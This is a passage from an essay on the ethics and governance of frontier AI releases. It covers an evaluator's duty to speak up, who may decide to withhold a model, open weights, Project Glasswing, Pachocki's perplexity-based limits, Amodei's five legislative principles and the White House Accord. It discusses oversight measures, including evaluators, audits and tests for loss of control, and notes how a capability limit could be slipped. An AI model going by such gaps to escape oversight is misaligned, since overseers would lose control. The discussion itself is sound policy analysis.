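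The researchers feared that the dismissals would discourage their colleagues from speaking, which could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator who doesn't know what is allowed will tend to say less. OpenAI could reduce the problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with METR and other outside evaluators. Written guidance is especially important because METR is neither a regulator nor part of the company, so a conversation with it may not count as a protected report under California's law.

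### How much a junior employee must give up

The evaluator might lose $500,000 in pay and shares if she went public about the disputed figure. If one overstep in ten costs an outsider $500, the extra 30,000 oversteps a month would cost outsiders $18 million a year. If she had a one-in-20 chance of getting the company to correct the figure and fix the fault, going public would save outsiders $900,000 on average in the first year, which is more than she would lose. Even so, few people would say that a junior employee must give up $500,000 to save strangers $900,000. Her manager would lose almost nothing by correcting the figure, so the duty falls on him first.

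The evaluator can't excuse everything by what she stands to lose, though. We expect much more of someone who pushed a child into the water than of a passer-by, whom we don't expect to risk her life to save the child. Davis's account is convincing for the same reason. The evaluator must not falsify her results, even if she would lose her job for being honest, because she would then be deceiving the hospitals herself.

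People have weaker moral obligations when their work is further from the danger. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, the designer Matuschak (2023) wondered whether he could go on inventing uses for language models, since publicising them might speed up a technology that he thought was moving too fast. He realised that a strict answer might end his career. He probably did not have to give it up over such a small and uncertain contribution, though he might reasonably have avoided projects that made the models more dangerous.

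Morality can require more of staff when the stakes are higher. If the evaluator had clear evidence of a fault that could kill thousands of people, and nobody else would reveal it, she would have to tell a regulator even if it ended her career. She would have the same duty if her company were hiding proof that a model it had shelved could safely save thousands of patients. Such cases are rare, and a junior employee is seldom the only person who knows.

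Senior staff usually have more savings, better job prospects and more influence, so they can speak up with less risk and a better chance of success. If Marks is right that they are also the most worried, they have the least excuse for leaving the warnings to junior staff. A senior researcher who agrees with the evaluator's objection should sign it too, because the company will find it harder to dismiss them both.

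## Who should have the authority to decide

A careful developer may decide to withhold a model from almost everyone, and people who wanted the model can then ask who gave the developer the right to make that decision. The AI Daily Brief quotes a critic on X who accuses Amodei of failing to understand the danger of concentrating control over access to intelligence. The objection is that a company that takes moral responsibility for a release also claims the right to decide for everyone.

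Deciding well is different from having the authority to decide. Suppose an engineer at a waterworks believes, correctly, that fluoride would protect the town's children from tooth decay, and he adds it to the supply without telling anyone. The children's teeth improve, but he has still wronged the townspeople, because they or their council had the right to decide what went into their water. The council would have been entitled to vote against fluoride, even though that would have been a mistake.

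The developer of the example model could likewise weigh the patients against Ms Smith perfectly and still lack the authority to decide for them. It can't ask each of them for consent, so any authority would have to come from an institution they can influence, such as a legislature. A chief executive can't supply that authority herself, because the people her decision affects can't vote her out and she profits from one of the answers.

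She might reply that the company owns the model and may do what it likes with it. Ownership is a poor defence of a dangerous release, because it doesn't entitle anyone to endanger other people. It is a better defence of withholding the model, since nobody normally needs permission not to sell something.

### Withholding as a use of power

The power a developer gains by withholding a model depends on how much people need it and whether they can get it elsewhere. Similarly, a baker who stops selling bread has little power over her customers if there is another bakery next door, but she can decide who eats if hers is the only one on an island. For about four months, hospitals can't get anything like the example model from another company.

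OpenAI had little of this power over GPT-2. It announced the model in February 2019 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. Many researchers called this a publicity stunt. Newspapers wrote about an AI too dangerous to release, and at first hardly anyone outside the company could test that claim. That August, two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, at about the same size. OpenAI released the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

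The charge that OpenAI was seeking publicity is hard to prove or disprove, since a company can sincerely fear a model and also enjoy the headlines. The critics' stronger complaint was that OpenAI was judging its own claim. OpenAI partly addressed this complaint by sharing larger versions of the model with a few university groups, though it chose the groups itself.

Anthropic had much more power over Claude Mythos Preview. When it announced the model in April 2026, it had no plan to make it generally available, according to Fortune (2026). Launch partners and roughly 40 other organisations could use it on their own systems and on open-source code. Anthropic said this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give the defenders of critical software a head start. The company also published a 244-page description of the model, but people without access had no way to check the abilities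 it described. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published such a description without selling the model.

Anthropic later invited another 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

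This is a sensible way to prevent a lot of damage with about 200 organisations. Many people who have never heard of Anthropic will benefit, because they use software that the partners repair. But this approach favours large organisations. A company whose software runs a small country's hospitals might serve only two million people, and most countries had nobody among the new partners. Some launch partners, such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia, also do business with Anthropic or have invested in it. Anthropic may have chosen well, but it was deciding whose software would be safer, and governments usually make that kind of decision.

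The American government soon took over part of the decision. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a successor model, Mythos 5, became unavailable and came under export controls, and that Anthropic restored access for some American organisations after the government approved it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) counts two interventions in about five weeks that restricted or delayed access to frontier models. An elected government has a better claim than a company to make such decisions, but it should make them under published rules that a court can enforce. Otherwise developers don't know what standard to meet, and officials can favour their friends.

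Keeping the strongest models for internal use, as some people at Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed, would concentrate power further. Fewer criminals could misuse the models, but accidents with them could still harm people outside the company. The company would have a research tool that nobody else had, and could use it to build a better one. With the example model, it might discover medicines, patent them and set the price. Patients, universities and most governments would have to accept whatever the company chose to share.

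In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns that AI could suddenly give dangerous actors enormous power and let them bypass democratic oversight, for example with a drone army that obeys unlawful orders. A company whose models nobody else could use or inspect would also be a concern, even if its current leaders were trustworthy, because they might not stay in charge.

### The case for openness

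Publishing a model's weights is one way to avoid such a gatekeeper. The 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers calls dependence on a few AI companies "digital feudalism". It criticizes developers for beginning to release open models only once they had better ones. OpenAI released its open model GPT-OSS two days before the stronger GPT-5, which it kept closed.

With open weights, a hospital could run the example model on its own computers without sending patient records to the developer. Its auditors could search for hidden faults, and its specialists could adapt the model to local diseases. According to the commentary, developers had already made 140,000 variants of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. The commentary also points out that others besides the developer can guard against misuse. Banks can block payments to criminals, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

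Publishing a model's weights would bring these benefits to people whom no company would think to include as partners. But a developer can't recall published weights, so one company makes that decision for everybody, and no parliament can reverse it. A developer that hosts its model leaves more for others to decide, though some patients could die before a vote widens access.

Openness is easiest to defend for models some way behind the frontier, because people have had time to learn what those models can do and can often get the same abilities elsewhere. But openness still leaves people dependent on large companies. The commentary accepts that only a few rich developers may be able to build open frontier models, and that those developers may stop publishing them.

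### Ways to hand over part of the decision

A company can give up some of its power without giving everyone the model, and embedded evaluators are the mildest way to do it. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows the practices it claims to follow, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. They might well discover that a manager had skipped a week's work on a known flaw, but they could only report it, and the company controls what they see. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the evaluators have less access than promised partly because companies have intellectual property to hide.

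An outside auditor sees less of a company than its employees do, but can apply the same standard to every company. The results of an audit depend on who writes the standard and who hires the auditor. An auditor whom the company can replace next year has a reason to be lenient.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes mandatory testing, with the government able to block any model that poses an unacceptable risk. A government agency, or private testers it authorised, would examine each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Licensing would be stricter, because a developer would need permission before releasing a model. Under Amodei's proposal, the developer could release a model unless the government blocked it.

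Developers could also bind one another through the common limits that OpenAI's Pachocki proposed on 22 November 2026, which they would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. Lower is better. Pachocki gives the logarithm:

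| Model | Log-perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | Unknown |

If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a model at 0.69 would be as uncertain as someone choosing between two. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so Pachocki wants a limit that developers can set before they know which abilities they would find beyond it. A shared limit would also help with the problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), which is that every company thinks slowing down alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

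But the measure needs work. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 800. One divides the page into 1,000 tokens and scores 0.80. The other divides it into 1,250 and scores 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would give both models the same score.

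Pachocki acknowledges that companies are hard to compare, and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous. His figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not name a first limit or a starting date. An agreement between rivals to hold back their products might break competition law, and Amodei has said that some kinds of coordination will need government support.

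Amodei went further on 30 November 2026 with five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail:

1. Developers must assess the risks when they start to train a new frontier model, when they start to use it internally, and when they release it. They must also disclose serious incidents.
2. The government, or testers it approves, must test and audit the models. The authorities can stop training, internal use or release under a clear procedure.
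3. Developers must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Developers must wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and an agency can extend the wait.
5. A model that reaches a given level of ability must meet matching safety standards, or the authorities can stop its training or deployment.

He would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Congress, unlike Anthropic, would have the authority to enact a ban, whether or not one would be wise.

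| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Watch its work and report on it | Every release, and how much they see |
| Outside audits | Check its claims against a standard | Whether to act on the findings |
| Mandatory testing | Block a model that fails | Anything the tests don't cover |
| Licensing | Refuse permission | Whether to apply |
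| Pachocki's common limits | Little, unless the companies invite them | The limits, together with its rivals |
| Amodei's five principles | Stop training, internal use or release | What to build, and whether to withhold it |

None of these arrangements would let outsiders make a company release a model. If a board shelved the example model because another product was more profitable, patients would have nobody to appeal to. Under patent law, a government can allow another manufacturer to make a patented medicine without the owner's agreement, usually in return for payment. It could have a similar power to require a company to open a hosted model to institutions that could use it safely. A government could abuse this power to use the model for surveillance, so a court should have to approve each order.

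### The White House Accord and the law

American companies are currently under far weaker constraints. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee it all.

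If the companies keep these promises, a warning will have more ways to reach the board. But the outside evaluator only assesses whether the controls work as intended. The signatories have accepted responsibility, but they still decide whether a release is acceptable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord isn't a law and establishes no common auditor or testing method.

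The Accord could still lead to something stronger. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman wants to discuss perplexity at those meetings. The Accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the promises into law.

Trump signed an executive order in June on reviewing frontier models before release, but the reviews are voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. California's law is in force, and New York and Illinois have passed their own. Amodei describes all three as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind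 the strongest state laws called the summer's hacking incidents a "warning shot". The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

### Rules that hinder rivals

Leading companies helped draft many of these proposals, so critics suspect regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He argues that only the largest developers can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they will write the rules and shut others out. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in June, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders.

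American aviation shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which checks that aircraft are safe. But for 40 years another agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes, and it never let a new company join the major carriers. Congress ended this system in 1978, and flying stayed safe. Safety rules don't have to protect existing companies, but a regulator that decides who may compete can easily end up protecting them.

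Anthropic's proposal at least exempts small companies. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up like Le Pogam's would probably be exempt. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue from a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold, but only 0.03% of Anthropic's $67 billion. Open-weight developers couldn't comply at all with a rule that made them monitor or recall released models.

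A company's self-interest doesn't show that a rule is bad. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales on principle, while bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. More useful questions are whether a rule would hold back the company proposing it and whether another rule could give the same protection with less harm to newcomers. Amodei's principles do fairly well on the first question, since they would let the authorities stop Anthropic's own training. Le Pogam's other complaint, that Amodei says nothing about keeping the officials honest, is partly unfair. Amodei's earlier essay asks for safeguards against political favouritism and limits the power to block models to four kinds of risk, but it doesn't explain how the safeguards would work.

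### Whether a company must seek outside constraint

A developer that accepts the responsibility view should want someone else to be able to overrule it. It profits from its releases, which biases its decisions about them, and it can't remove that bias by thinking harder. If several developers each decide alone, the most optimistic one effectively decides for all of them. Even a developer with perfect judgement would be in the position of the engineer at the waterworks. Amodei accepts part of this argument. In a passage thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

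A company has a duty to seek fair constraints on itself. It should support rules that would cost it money, say openly what its lobbyists ask for, and accept good rules that others have drafted. Endorsing whatever law suits it doesn't meet this duty. For example, a law that protected the company from lawsuits in return for filing a few forms would remove a constraint it already has.

Governments may decline to act. Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI, and it isn't yet clear what the incoming Democratic Congress will pass. Government inaction doesn't transfer authority to the company, but the company still has to decide what to do with its model. Like a passer-by who has to direct traffic because she reached a road accident before the police, the company should do only what is necessary, explain its decisions to the people they affect, and hand over to the government when it is ready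 to act.

For the example model, this favours a trial at a few medical institutes over publishing the weights or shelving the model, because a trial leaves the most for others to decide. The developer should publish its reasons and hear from patients, hospitals and small businesses such as Ms Smith's, within a fixed time so that consultation can't delay the decision indefinitely. It could also sign a contract that lets an outside evaluator halt the launch and protects her from dismissal for doing so. Someone outside the company should also review any decision to withhold the model.

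If a legislature has considered the matter and allowed such models, the developer should take that seriously as evidence of what the public will accept. The developer may still wait, since the law doesn't require a release. If a legislature sets a fair limit, the developer has to obey it, even when sure it would have chosen a better one. It can argue for changing the law, as the engineer could have argued for fluoride at a council meeting.
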